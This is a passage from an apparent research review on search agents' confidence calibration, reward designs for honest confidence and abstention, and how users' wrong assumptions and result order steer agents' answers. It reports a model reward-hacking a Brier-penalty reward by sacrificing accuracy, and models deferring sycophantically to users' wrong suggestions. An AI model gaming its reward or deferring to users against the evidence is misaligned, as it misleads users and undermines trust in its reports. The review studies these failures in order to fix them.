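All 100 answers fall into one bin here, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.95| = 0.35.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

[60 × (0.95 − 1)² + 40 × (0.95 − 0)²] / 100 = 0.3625

Nearly all of this comes from the 40 wrong answers.

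If the agent had written "60%" every time, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.24, but a reader couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An agent that wrote "90%" next to its right answers and "10%" next to its wrong ones would have a perfect AUROC and a Brier score of 0.01, but its ECE would be 0.10, worse than the zero of the agent that always wrote "60%".

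### Search made a small model surer of its mistakes

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One answered without tools, one was prompted to use a tool, and one was trained with reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The researchers averaged stated confidence over the questions that all three versions got wrong, so that the averages covered the same questions. Each cell below gives accuracy, followed by this average confidence.

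| Test | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

Search raised the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and training raised it further. Code had the opposite effect.

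The model trained to search was clearly more confident in the answers it still got wrong, but these numbers don't establish the marked overall deterioration in calibration that Xuan and colleagues describe. Without search, the model was right on 15.5% of Natural Questions. If it was about 88% confident throughout, its confidence was more than 70 points too high on average. The version trained to search had an ECE of 0.528, so the average gap probably shrank, because accuracy rose much faster than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.67 without search, compared with an ECE of 0.699 for the trained version.

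The researchers attribute this to differences in the feedback the two tools give. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search engine nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The model may then treat having searched as enough checking, and take a page that shares words with the question as support for its answer.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Xuan and colleagues used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the type of question could account for some of the difference. The model was also more confident about mathematics to begin with, which left more room for its confidence to fall. A more direct test would have the search engine sometimes return a warning that no result matches the question well.

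Another possibility is that models become more confident as they accumulate text. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey that reports this effect, and adds that an agent that has committed to an action tends to justify it. Length alone can't explain the results in the table, because confidence fell when models ran code, which also adds text.

All of these results come from a model with 3 billion parameters. Xuan and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion and leave open whether the pattern holds in larger ones.

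### A reward for honest confidence

An outcome reward pays the same for a right answer at any stated confidence, so it gives a model no reason to be honest about its doubts. One remedy is to subtract a Brier penalty from the reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − λ(q − z)²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose λ = 1 and the model has a probability p of being right. Its expected reward works out to

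p² − (q − p)²

The average score is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p. If p = 0.6, a model that states 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while one that claims certainty earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

This reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model reports zero confidence. A right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer also earns 0. If a model reports zero confidence in all eight attempts at a hard question, every attempt scores 0, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce even if one of the answers was right.

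Something like this may have happened in training. With λ = 1, the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on Natural Questions fell to 0.091, but its accuracy also fell, from 43.1% to 22.3%. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose slightly on Natural Questions but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

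Their alternative is a margin-separated reward:

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁[1 − (1 − q)²]
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q²

A right answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0. To find the confidence that pays best, set the derivative of the expected reward to zero:

2β₁p(1 − q) − 2β₂(1 − p)q = 0

q = β₁p / [β₁p + β₂(1 − p)]

If the weights β₁ and β₂ are equal, a model does best by honestly reporting p, its probability of being right. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by claiming 75% confidence. If β₂ is twice β₁, the same model does best by claiming 43%.

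When both weights equal β, the new reward is also just a rescaled version of the earlier one, equal to (1 + β) times the earlier reward with λ = β / (1 + β). GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the factor of (1 + β) makes almost no difference. Weights of 0.5 would therefore give nearly the same training as λ = 1/3, which Xuan and colleagues tested separately. That version also has a margin, since a right answer earns at least 2/3.

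The results for the 3-billion-parameter model fit this:

| Reward | Natural Questions: accuracy, ECE | SimpleQA-verified: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1%, 0.528 | 34.8%, 0.610 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1 | 22.3%, 0.091 | 21.2%, 0.027 |
| Brier penalty, λ = 1/3 | 44.5%, 0.307 | 35.8%, 0.203 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5%, 0.303 | 36.6%, 0.192 |

The fall from 0.610 to 0.192 is the paper's headline 68% reduction. An ECE of 0.30 on Natural Questions is still poor, and the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE on HotpotQA fell by only 23%. AUROC also rose from 0.600 to 0.699 for the smaller model on Natural Questions, so training did more than lower every confidence by the same amount.

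### Does the training carry over to live search?

The agents had trained with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Xuan and colleagues then connected them to a live web search service and tested them again on SimpleQA-verified. They report that the agents trained with the margin-separated reward were better calibrated than those rewarded only for correctness, and about as accurate.

Live search also greatly raised accuracy, from 34.8% to 76.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness. A model that always reported 95% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.60 at 34.8% accuracy and 0.19 at 76.2%. Better search can therefore remove much of the calibration error without making the model any better at recognizing its mistakes.

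Rescaling a model's stated confidence after training is an alternative that takes less compute. Xuan and colleagues compared their method with one form of rescaling, but they fixed its strength in advance instead of fitting it to data, which makes it a weak baseline. A fitted correction can do much better. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026), it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.618 to 0.029 on a set of factual questions that a model answered without retrieval.

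Search makes corrections to a model's confidence less dependable, because the relation between confidence and accuracy changes as the agent reads. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026) fitted a correction to three models' confidence before they had retrieved anything. The correction still helped after one or two retrieval steps, but after three, the corrected confidence scores were worse than the raw ones for every model. A developer would probably have to fit a separate correction for each stage of the search.

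Reward training is also limited because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model produces. A model that almost never states 30% confidence gets little chance to learn when 30% would be right. Wang, Luo and colleagues studied this problem in mathematics and reasoning without search. Before training, the models they tested stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Training with the λ = 1 reward lowered ECE but did not improve AUROC, because the model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few high values.

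One remedy is to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to give a wider range of confidence figures by imitating answers whose figures have been adjusted. The method samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 were right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. Adding this stage improved both calibration and AUROC for five reinforcement learning methods. It would be worth trying on search agents, which face the same problem.

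### Overconfident scores can still be useful

In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two larger open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, to state their confidence in their answers on BrowseComp. The stated confidence was inaccurate as a probability but useful for ranking answers. When DeepSeek claimed 90–94% confidence, it was right 53% of the time. Below 70%, both models were almost always wrong. Above 95%, they were right more than twice as often as they were overall.

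Ou and colleagues used that order to decide when an agent should try again. They chose a confidence threshold using a separate set of questions. If an answer fell below it, the agent tried again, up to ten attempts in all. If no attempt reached the threshold, the system kept the answer with the highest confidence. For the version in the fourth row below, they also told the agent to avoid its earlier low-confidence answers.

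| Method | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote of ten attempts | 47.5% | 36.7% |
| Vote of ten, weighted by confidence | 52.2% | 38.7% |
| Retry when confidence is low | 54.5% (3.9 attempts on average) | 41.8% (5.7 attempts) |
| At least one of ten attempts right | 70.3% | 68.6% |

Retrying beat voting while using roughly half the attempts. The advantage was less consistent on a Chinese version of the test, where DeepSeek scored 54.3% with retrying and 59.9% with a majority vote. The last row shows how many correct answers the models found but did not identify as correct.

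The instructions may have contributed to the overconfidence. They told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find one.

### Figures for 2026 models

The most recent published calibration figures for leading models with web search appear to come from June 2026. For *LoHoSearch*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a map of the links among 7 million Wikipedia entries to write 544 questions about obscure subjects. They gave eleven models a search tool and a page reader. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate at 34.7%, with a calibration error of 48 points. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 15.6% right, but its calibration error was lower, at 31 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 13.3% right, with a calibration error of 72 points.

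These figures are rough because some models did not state their confidence when asked. The questions were also selected to be difficult, because the researchers removed those that another search agent answered correctly in repeated attempts. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on these unless it could detect that they were unusually hard.

Confidence again helped to pick out good answers. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered each question 16 times, choosing the most confident answer gave 24.6% accuracy, compared with about 9% for a single attempt. It also beat two forms of voting.

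Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models searched a closed folder instead of the web. They answered 83–89% of the questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 68–81% when it also held irrelevant ones. Sánchez reports that the models stated much the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. This was a small study by one author at a company, and an audit of its automatic grader found that some conclusions depended on how the grader marked answers.

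Models can do much better when they are given the possible answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), two of 15 leading models had lower Brier scores than a human tester on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a score of 0.103, but it wasn't the most accurate. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

An agent can also decline to answer. Training on correctness discourages this, as Yang and colleagues found with deleted evidence. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-7B replied "I don't know" to 15 of 80 questions before such training and to only three after it. Accuracy on all 80 questions rose from 41% to 51%, but the share of attempted answers that were right rose only from 51% to 53%.

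The obvious fix, rewarding "I don't know", gives a model a reason to decline questions it could learn to answer. If a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.5, the model does best to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. When researchers tried this on a 3-billion-parameter model, it declined 53% of questions and got only 31% right.

BAPO gives "I don't know" a reward of 0.5 only when none of the eight attempts at a question is right. If two of the eight said "I don't know" and the rest were wrong, GRPO would score those two at about +1.7 and the others at about −0.6. If only correct answers were rewarded, all eight would score zero.

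Even this restricted reward led the model to give up early, so the researchers added two more rules. The reward stays off while accuracy is still improving, unless the share of "I don't know" answers falls below 5%. Once accuracy levels off, the reward applies except on questions where the eight attempts produced at least four different answers, which suggests the model is still exploring.

With both rules, the 3-billion-parameter model declined 17% of questions and got 45% right, about the same accuracy as with a correctness reward alone. When the 7-billion-parameter model attempted an answer, it was right about 58% of the time on average over four tests, up from about 52%, but its overall accuracy fell by one point. About three-quarters of the questions it declined were ones the model trained only on the correctness reward couldn't answer in five tries, and it declined the other quarter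 too readily.

The experiments used a local copy of Wikipedia and models of up to 14 billion parameters. On the live web, an agent would also have to distinguish unpublished facts from those it hasn't found yet.

### Confidence in long answers

All the rewards so far need an answer that is simply right or wrong. But a long cited answer can contain twenty claims, some right and some wrong, and readers can't tell from one overall confidence figure which claims to check.

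Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to split an answer into claims and give each its own confidence. They first tried a single reward for both accuracy and calibration, and about 95% of the confidence scores ended up above 0.9. As more claims became correct, high confidence was usually the right choice. GRPO also compares whole answers that make different claims, so the differences in reward mostly reflected which claims were true rather than how well the confidence fitted each one.

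Researchers had more success training calibration and accuracy separately. They first showed the model pairs of answers that made the same claims with different confidence figures, and trained it to prefer the answer whose figures better matched the accuracy of its claims. They then trained it to make more accurate claims, leaving the confidence figures out of the update. To produce the final answer, the system drops claims below a chosen confidence level and writes from the rest.

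On FactBench, a test of long factual answers, Llama 3.1 8B's AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.667. On biographies, its accuracy rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) worsened from 0.124 to 0.189. The model wrote these answers from memory, and the researchers used search only to check the claims. It is an open question whether the method works for an agent that writes from web pages.

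In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli and colleagues (2026) tried to calibrate confidence without retraining the model. Their system splits an answer into claims, scores each claim by checking it and testing whether it recurs in other sampled answers, and then corrects the scores using questions with known answers. For GPT-4o, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.006 on trivia questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the ECE was 0.412, much worse than the 0.118 from rescaling confidence in the whole answer. GPT-4o had learned some of the misconceptions, so its checks confirmed them.

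### Confidence that changes during the search

A research agent could also update its confidence as it reads. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) breaks a report into smaller questions and uses a model that updates a confidence score after each search and each page. The score is meant to reflect how well the evidence so far supports the current conclusion, and it can fall when sources disagree.

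On xBench-DeepSearch, a test of difficult research questions, the model's normalized ECE was 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36 and GPT-4o's 0.39. Yuan and colleagues did not measure whether the confidence attached to claims in the finished reports was accurate.

In the paper's worked example, the agent's confidence rises most when it has learned nothing new, which suggests a possible weakness. The agent is researching the principles of the investor Duan Yongping, and its first search returns a headline that lists three of them. Its confidence is 3. It then opens that result and finds only the same headline, but its confidence rises to 8. After another search, its confidence drops to 5. One example can't show how often confidence rises without new information.

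### Choosing words that match the probability

Most answers express doubt in words such as "probably" instead of percentages. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust the wording in four steps:

1. They estimate the model's confidence, for example from how many of 20 sampled answers agree.
2. They correct the estimate with a formula fitted to questions with known answers.
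3. They look up hedging phrases that convey roughly the corrected probability.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with those phrases.

The correction, called Platt scaling, is

corrected confidence = σ(w × log(c / (1 − c)) + b)

Here c is the original confidence, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. With w = 0.5 and b = −1.07, for instance, a confidence of 95% becomes 60%, so a phrase like "almost certainly" would change to a weaker one.

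The method cut calibration error in the wording by up to 58% and did better than telling a model to hedge. Three language models, checked against human ratings, rated how confident each phrase sounds in place of human readers. The tests used short questions without web search. With web search, agreement among 20 answers could be misleading, because every run might have relied on the same mistaken page.

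### Should confidence depend on the sources?

A careful person would be less sure of a parking deadline found on a motoring site than of one on the town's own page, and finding the same article on five more sites wouldn't make them any surer. None of the methods described here treats the quality or independence of sources as a separate factor in confidence. Yuan and colleagues come closest, because their score changes as evidence arrives, but they don't test whether it distinguishes good sources from bad ones or independent reports from copies.

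In principle, an agent trained with a Brier penalty could learn these distinctions. If answers based on forums are wrong more often, lower confidence in them earns a higher reward. But the agents trained by Xuan and colleagues and by Liu, Yin and colleagues saw only Wikipedia, where every page has the same publisher, so they had little chance to learn them.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists contradictory search results as a source of uncertainty and suggests responding with verification, repeated queries or outside evidence. Repeated queries won't help much if they keep returning copies of one article.

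A trainer could instead use claims known to be true or false and vary the pages that support them. The right confidence would rise with each independent report but stay the same when a page only copied an earlier one. Testing the agent on new claims would show whether its confidence follows the evidence or only the number of pages. The test should include outdated official pages, so the agent can't do well just by trusting official addresses.

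## How a wrong assumption in the question steers the search

An agent can weigh its sources carefully and still go wrong if the question led it to the wrong pages. Suppose the driver in Eastmere says she thinks she has 21 days to appeal and asks the agent to check. If the agent searches for "parking appeal 21 days", it will mostly find the motoring sites that repeat the old limit, and it may miss the town's page.

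Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people also choose search terms that lean toward what they already believe. The researchers then had other people search Google for assigned terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics tested, people's opinions afterwards differed in the direction of the assigned term. When people with different terms about caffeine saw identical results, their opinions didn't differ, so the search results had caused the earlier differences.

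A search agent writes its own search terms, but the user's wording can influence them. WebGPT's small test of how a question's stance affects the response compared only the answers, so it couldn't show whether the searches caused any errors.

### Ten models and a suggested answer

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded every query, page opening and answer from ten models. A program generated 1,000 small worlds, each with 19–29 documents and a question with a known answer. The people and events were fictional, so the models could not have learned these facts in training.

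The researchers used 200 of the worlds to test the effect of suggesting an answer. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three firsthand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, the right answer, and three later documents name Maren Corvane. Agents could make eight tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. In one version, they received only the question. In another, the user also said they believed the answer was Corvane but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

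In the table below, "opposing evidence" means a document that supports the right answer. Each of the last three columns gives the rate without a suggestion, then the rate with the wrong suggestion.

| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found opposing evidence | Opened it | Chose the wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0%, 20.5% | 75.5%, 20.5% | 19%, 12% |
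| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5%, 34.5% | 75.5%, 33.0% | 1%, 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5%, 66.0% | 58.0%, 25.5% | 2%, 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5%, 75.0% | 74.5%, 67.5% | 23%, 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5%, 75.3% | 75.5%, 73.7% | 1%, 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3%, 75.4% | 75.3%, 74.4% | 5%, 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5%, 75.5% | 73.5%, 75.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5%, 80.5% | 76.5%, 78.0% | 1%, 1% |
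| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0%, 79.0% | 76.5%, 77.0% | 0%, 0% |

Xiao and Yu left out the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it often returned empty responses, more often in one version than in the other.

Luna and Sol usually failed to find the opposing evidence. The suggested name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries when the user didn't mention it and in 79% when the user did. For Sol, the share rose from 15% to 68%. The search tool matched keywords, so queries that included the name brought up documents that contained it. Luna always opened opposing evidence when it found any, and seldom chose the wrong answer afterwards.

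Qwen3-Next found the evidence in most runs but often did not open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax still opened it in most runs, but after opening it they chose the wrong answer more often than they had without the suggestion. MiniMax also opened it somewhat less often.

Repeating the user's suggestion in a query is not always harmful. Opus 5 put the suggested name in 29% of its queries, up from 16%, but it still found the opposing evidence as often as before.

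When the user suggested the right answer, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna. An agent that ignored every suggestion would lose that benefit.

### Telling the agent to look for contrary evidence

Xiao and Yu tried adding one of two instructions when the user had suggested a wrong answer. The first told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second told it to read at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in accuracy, followed by the change in how often the agent opened opposing evidence, both in percentage points.

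| Model | Seek contrary evidence | Read both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0, +34.0 | +16.5, +20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0, +39.5 | +21.0, +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0, +22.5 | +1.5, +4.0 |
| GLM-5 | +30.1, +1.5 | +11.2, +0.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5, +7.0 | −12.5, +4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0, +0.5 | −2.0, −1.0 |

Reading both sides helped Luna and Sol only about half as much as seeking contrary evidence did, perhaps because the agent could do it only for answers it had already seen. If every search result named Corvane, the agent had no other answer to read about.

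GLM-5 improved without opening much more evidence, so it probably made better use of what it was already reading. The improvement was larger than the drop caused by the wrong suggestion. Before the instruction, GLM-5 had declined to choose an answer in 22% of runs, and the instruction may have made it decline less often.

MiniMax opened more opposing evidence and became less accurate, which can happen if an instruction makes a model worse at judging what it reads. Suppose an agent opens opposing evidence in 68 of 100 runs and answers 55% of those correctly, for about 37 right answers. If an instruction raises that to 75 runs but lowers the success rate to 36%, the agent gets only 27 right.

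The instruction to seek contrary evidence could lower the success rate when the agent already favors the right answer. The agent then searches for evidence against that answer, and each world contains three documents that provide it. Reading both sides could also make the evidence look evenly balanced, so that the agent falls back on the user's opinion. The study did not test either explanation.

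*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar instructions on a puzzle in which a model had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing new triples and learning whether they fit. Models tended to propose triples that matched their current guess, which often couldn't expose a mistake. Instructions to consider opposites or a competing rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned before answering. But the instruction about a competing rule lowered the success rate of some models that didn't reason first, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 33% to 10%.

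### The first search result

A neutral query can still return a misleading page first. In another 200 worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first set of results to include one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one unrelated document. They then swapped the positions of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. Nine of the ten models chose the wrong answer more often when the misleading document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax, and was 26 for Opus 5 and 45.5 for Sol. Fable 5 had too many missing responses to determine the effect.

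GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of runs. When it did choose, it seems to have nearly always picked the name in the top result, so its low figure doesn't mean that it was good at ignoring the order.

Some models went wrong because they stopped reading too soon. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened the document with the right answer in only 58 of 200 runs, but it never chose the wrong answer when it did. Sol opened that document in 193 runs but still chose the wrong answer in 69% of those runs.

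When the researchers instead put all the relevant documents in the prompt, they detected an order effect only for Qwen3-Next, at 7.5 points. The evidence also differed, so this doesn't establish that searching makes models more sensitive to order. The prompt contained three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent that had to search could make only three tool calls, so it often had little more than one document on each side. Order may matter more when the evidence is evenly split. Giving models the same two documents in a prompt, with no search, would be a fairer comparison.

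The order of search results may also matter less in longer investigations. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted documents supporting false conclusions among the pages available to research agents. The documents' rank in the search results had limited influence on whether the agents adopted those conclusions.

A bad start can also affect later searches. Xiao and Yu gave agents either ten earlier steps that had followed a dead end or ten steps about unrelated documents. After the dead end, seven models were 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search, and Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely. MiniMax showed no effect. Telling the agents that someone else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. Every model switched in every test world when it had no earlier work to read, so removing failed steps from an agent's input might help.

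### Bad searching or deference to the user?

A model that accepts a wrong suggestion may be looking for evidence that confirms it, or it may be deferring to the user. Xiao and Yu's experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They also asked models to state their own first guess before searching, which caused no detectable loss of accuracy. But those guesses differed in content from the user's suggestions and were not always wrong, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

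*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to the user, a third party or a lookup tool, in multiple-choice questions without web search. A similar design could help show why wrong assumptions mislead search agents. If a wrong name in someone else's notes misled them as much as a user's suggestion did, deference to the user could not be the main cause.

The size of the effect on the real web is also uncertain. The documents in the invented worlds were about 17 words long and stated their claims outright, while a real page can bury the answer among exceptions. Commercial search engines do more than match keywords, so a wrong name in the query may hide less of the opposing evidence.

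### Changing sides during a conversation

A user can also ask about the same topic from several angles. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, tested this with 1,180 conversations about contested subjects such as nutrition and vaccines. Each had about 15 questions, some asking for counter-evidence or challenging the methods behind a claim. For each question, the model wrote a search query and received the top 20 pages from Google. GPT-4o then labeled each answer supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

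Out of 14 possible changes of label in a conversation, GPT-4o-mini averaged 9.2, Llama 4 Maverick 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.9. These counts may not measure changes of position, because the judge's instructions define "supportive" as agreeing with the question's premise. Suppose a user asks how coffee protects the heart, and then how it damages the heart. A model that consistently says coffee is good for the heart would go from supportive to critical. A model that agreed with both questions would be supportive both times and appear perfectly stable. (The judge also saw the earlier conversation, so it may not always have applied the definition so literally.)

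The paper combines three measures into a "chameleon score":

C = √[(S² + K² + R²) / 3]

Here S is the share of possible label changes that occurred, K is the confidence the judge inferred when the label changed, and R is the share of sources the model had already used earlier in the conversation. Including R is questionable, since returning to a good source is often sensible. The reported scores also don't fit the formula. GPT-4o-mini's average S was about 0.65 and its average R about 0.80, so its average score should be at least 0.60 even if K were zero, but the paper reports 0.51.

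Xiao and Yu's experiment is more informative about why a model goes along with the user, because the right answer stays fixed and the record includes what the agent found. Unlike the experiment, the conversation study examines how answers change when the user keeps pressing.

Newer models still give in to users in conversations without search. In *FIGS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave sycophantic responses 27.4% of the time. A standing instruction to hold its position under pressure while staying warm toward the user cut that rate to 8.2%.

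Ratnakar and Raghavendra suggest training models with a reward that penalizes changes of stance over a whole conversation, but they did not test this. Such a penalty would also discourage a model from correcting itself after finding better evidence.

### Remedies for loaded questions

One remedy is to change which pages reach the model. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*, trained a small model to rank pages by how well they help a language model resist a misleading question. For each training question, they generated five altered versions. For example, one altered question assumes that Steve Jobs still runs Apple. If a language model using a given page answered four of the five versions correctly, the page scored 0.8. The small model learned to predict these scores.

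With this ranker, a language model answered 52.6% of altered test questions correctly, compared with 40.9% with a standard ranker. Most of that gain came from better ranking in general, because accuracy on neutral questions also rose, from 46.1% to 53.9%. Altering a question lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with this ranker, compared with 5.2 points with the standard one. About a third of the altered questions contained an unrelated sentence rather than a false assumption. The ranker can't recover a page that the original search missed.

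Another approach, used in *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is to have one agent propose an answer and a second, working independently, look for reasons to reject it. In one run, the first agent proposed Alibaba as the company that fitted a set of clues. The second found that Alibaba's listing year and its finance chief's background didn't match the clues, and the first then found the right company, VNET.

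Adding the second agent raised the average score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, from 51.8 to 55.5 on five search tests. Training for the procedure raised it to 64.7. The tests did not include wrong answers suggested by users, so it is unknown whether the second agent would also protect against those.

The agent could also rewrite the question neutrally before searching. For the Eastmere driver, it would search for the appeal deadline without mentioning 21 days. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which turning a user's statement into a question reduced sycophancy more than explicit instructions did. But *Masking or Mitigating?* (2026), which tested rewritten queries for other retrieval biases, found that every rewriting method made the search more sensitive to how often a document repeated the query's words.

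As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether neutral rewriting stops a search agent from following a wrong assumption. A test could hide the user's suggestion only during the search, or keep it hidden until the agent had chosen an answer. The first version would probably help Luna and Sol, whose queries repeated the suggestion. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax might need the second, because they sometimes gave the user's suggested answer even after opening the right evidence. In both versions, the agent would need to see the original question before replying, so it could tell the driver that her 21-day figure was out of date.

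Training could make such rewriting unnecessary. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses pairs of multiple-choice questions, one of which includes a wrong answer that the user prefers, and trains the model to answer both the same way. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) gave separate rewards for resisting pressure and for staying faithful to the evidence, which reduced one form of sycophancy by up to 17 points. Neither method trained an agent to search.

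Training a search agent on paired questions with opposite assumptions also appears untested in published work as of December 2026. Rewarding the agent only for giving matching answers would be risky, because it could learn to be vague or to ignore users. The title of *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) describes the second problem. The training pairs should therefore include questions from users who are right, and the reward should depend on whether each answer is correct. Comparing the pages the agent finds for the two versions of a question would show whether it has learned to search more widely or only to disagree with the user.

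## The countries, languages and politics of the cited pages

Even a neutrally worded question can lead to one-sided sources. The results can depend on the question's language and the user's location, and both the search engine and the model may favor pages from certain countries or political camps.

### News about Latin America

Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, compared the news sources that search engines and language models return for 1,901 events from April and May 2025. The events concerned Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn each headline into a question, such as how Colombia's government had responded to a UN warning about indigenous groups. They put the questions to three search engines and four models with web search. They asked in English and in the local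 language, with the user's location set to the country concerned or to the United States.

They measured local news as the share of news outlets in a response that came from the country in question. For diversity, they used the effective number of outlets:

N = 1 / C

Here C is the chance that an outlet picked at random from one response matches an outlet picked at random from another. If C is 2%, N is 50. A system that keeps citing the same few newspapers gets a low N, even if each response lists many sources.

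In the table, a local user asks in the local language from inside the country, and a foreign user asks in English from the United States. N covers questions about the same country.

| System | N, local user | N, foreign user | Domestic news for local users, compared with the average search engine (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 24 | 80 | |
| Bing | 54 | 87 | |
| Yahoo | 45 | 83 | |
| GPT-4o mini | 16 | 12 | −3.6 |
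| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29 | 33 | −9.2 |
| Grok 3 | 42 | 45 | −9.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 18 | 35 | −11.6 |

Only 41.3% of the news that search engines returned to local users was domestic, and all four models returned a smaller share. Results were mixed for the other combinations of language and location. For someone asking in English from inside the country, GPT-4o mini's share of domestic news was 5.9 percentage points higher than the search engines', and Grok's was 7.6 points lower.

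Language models use less diverse news than search engines for English questions, but for local users Grok and Claude drew on more outlets than Google did. The paper's title gives the first finding without limiting it to English questions.

A domestic outlet isn't always the better source. One sample question, listed under Venezuela, is about a case before the US Supreme Court, which American newspapers are well placed to cover. All four models were also old by the time the study appeared in November 2026.

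### Is the slant in the search index or the model?

Kerche and colleagues gave the search engines the user's exact question, while the models wrote their own queries and used search services that the companies say little about. The difference between a model and Google could therefore come from the queries, the index of pages searched, or the model's choice among the results.

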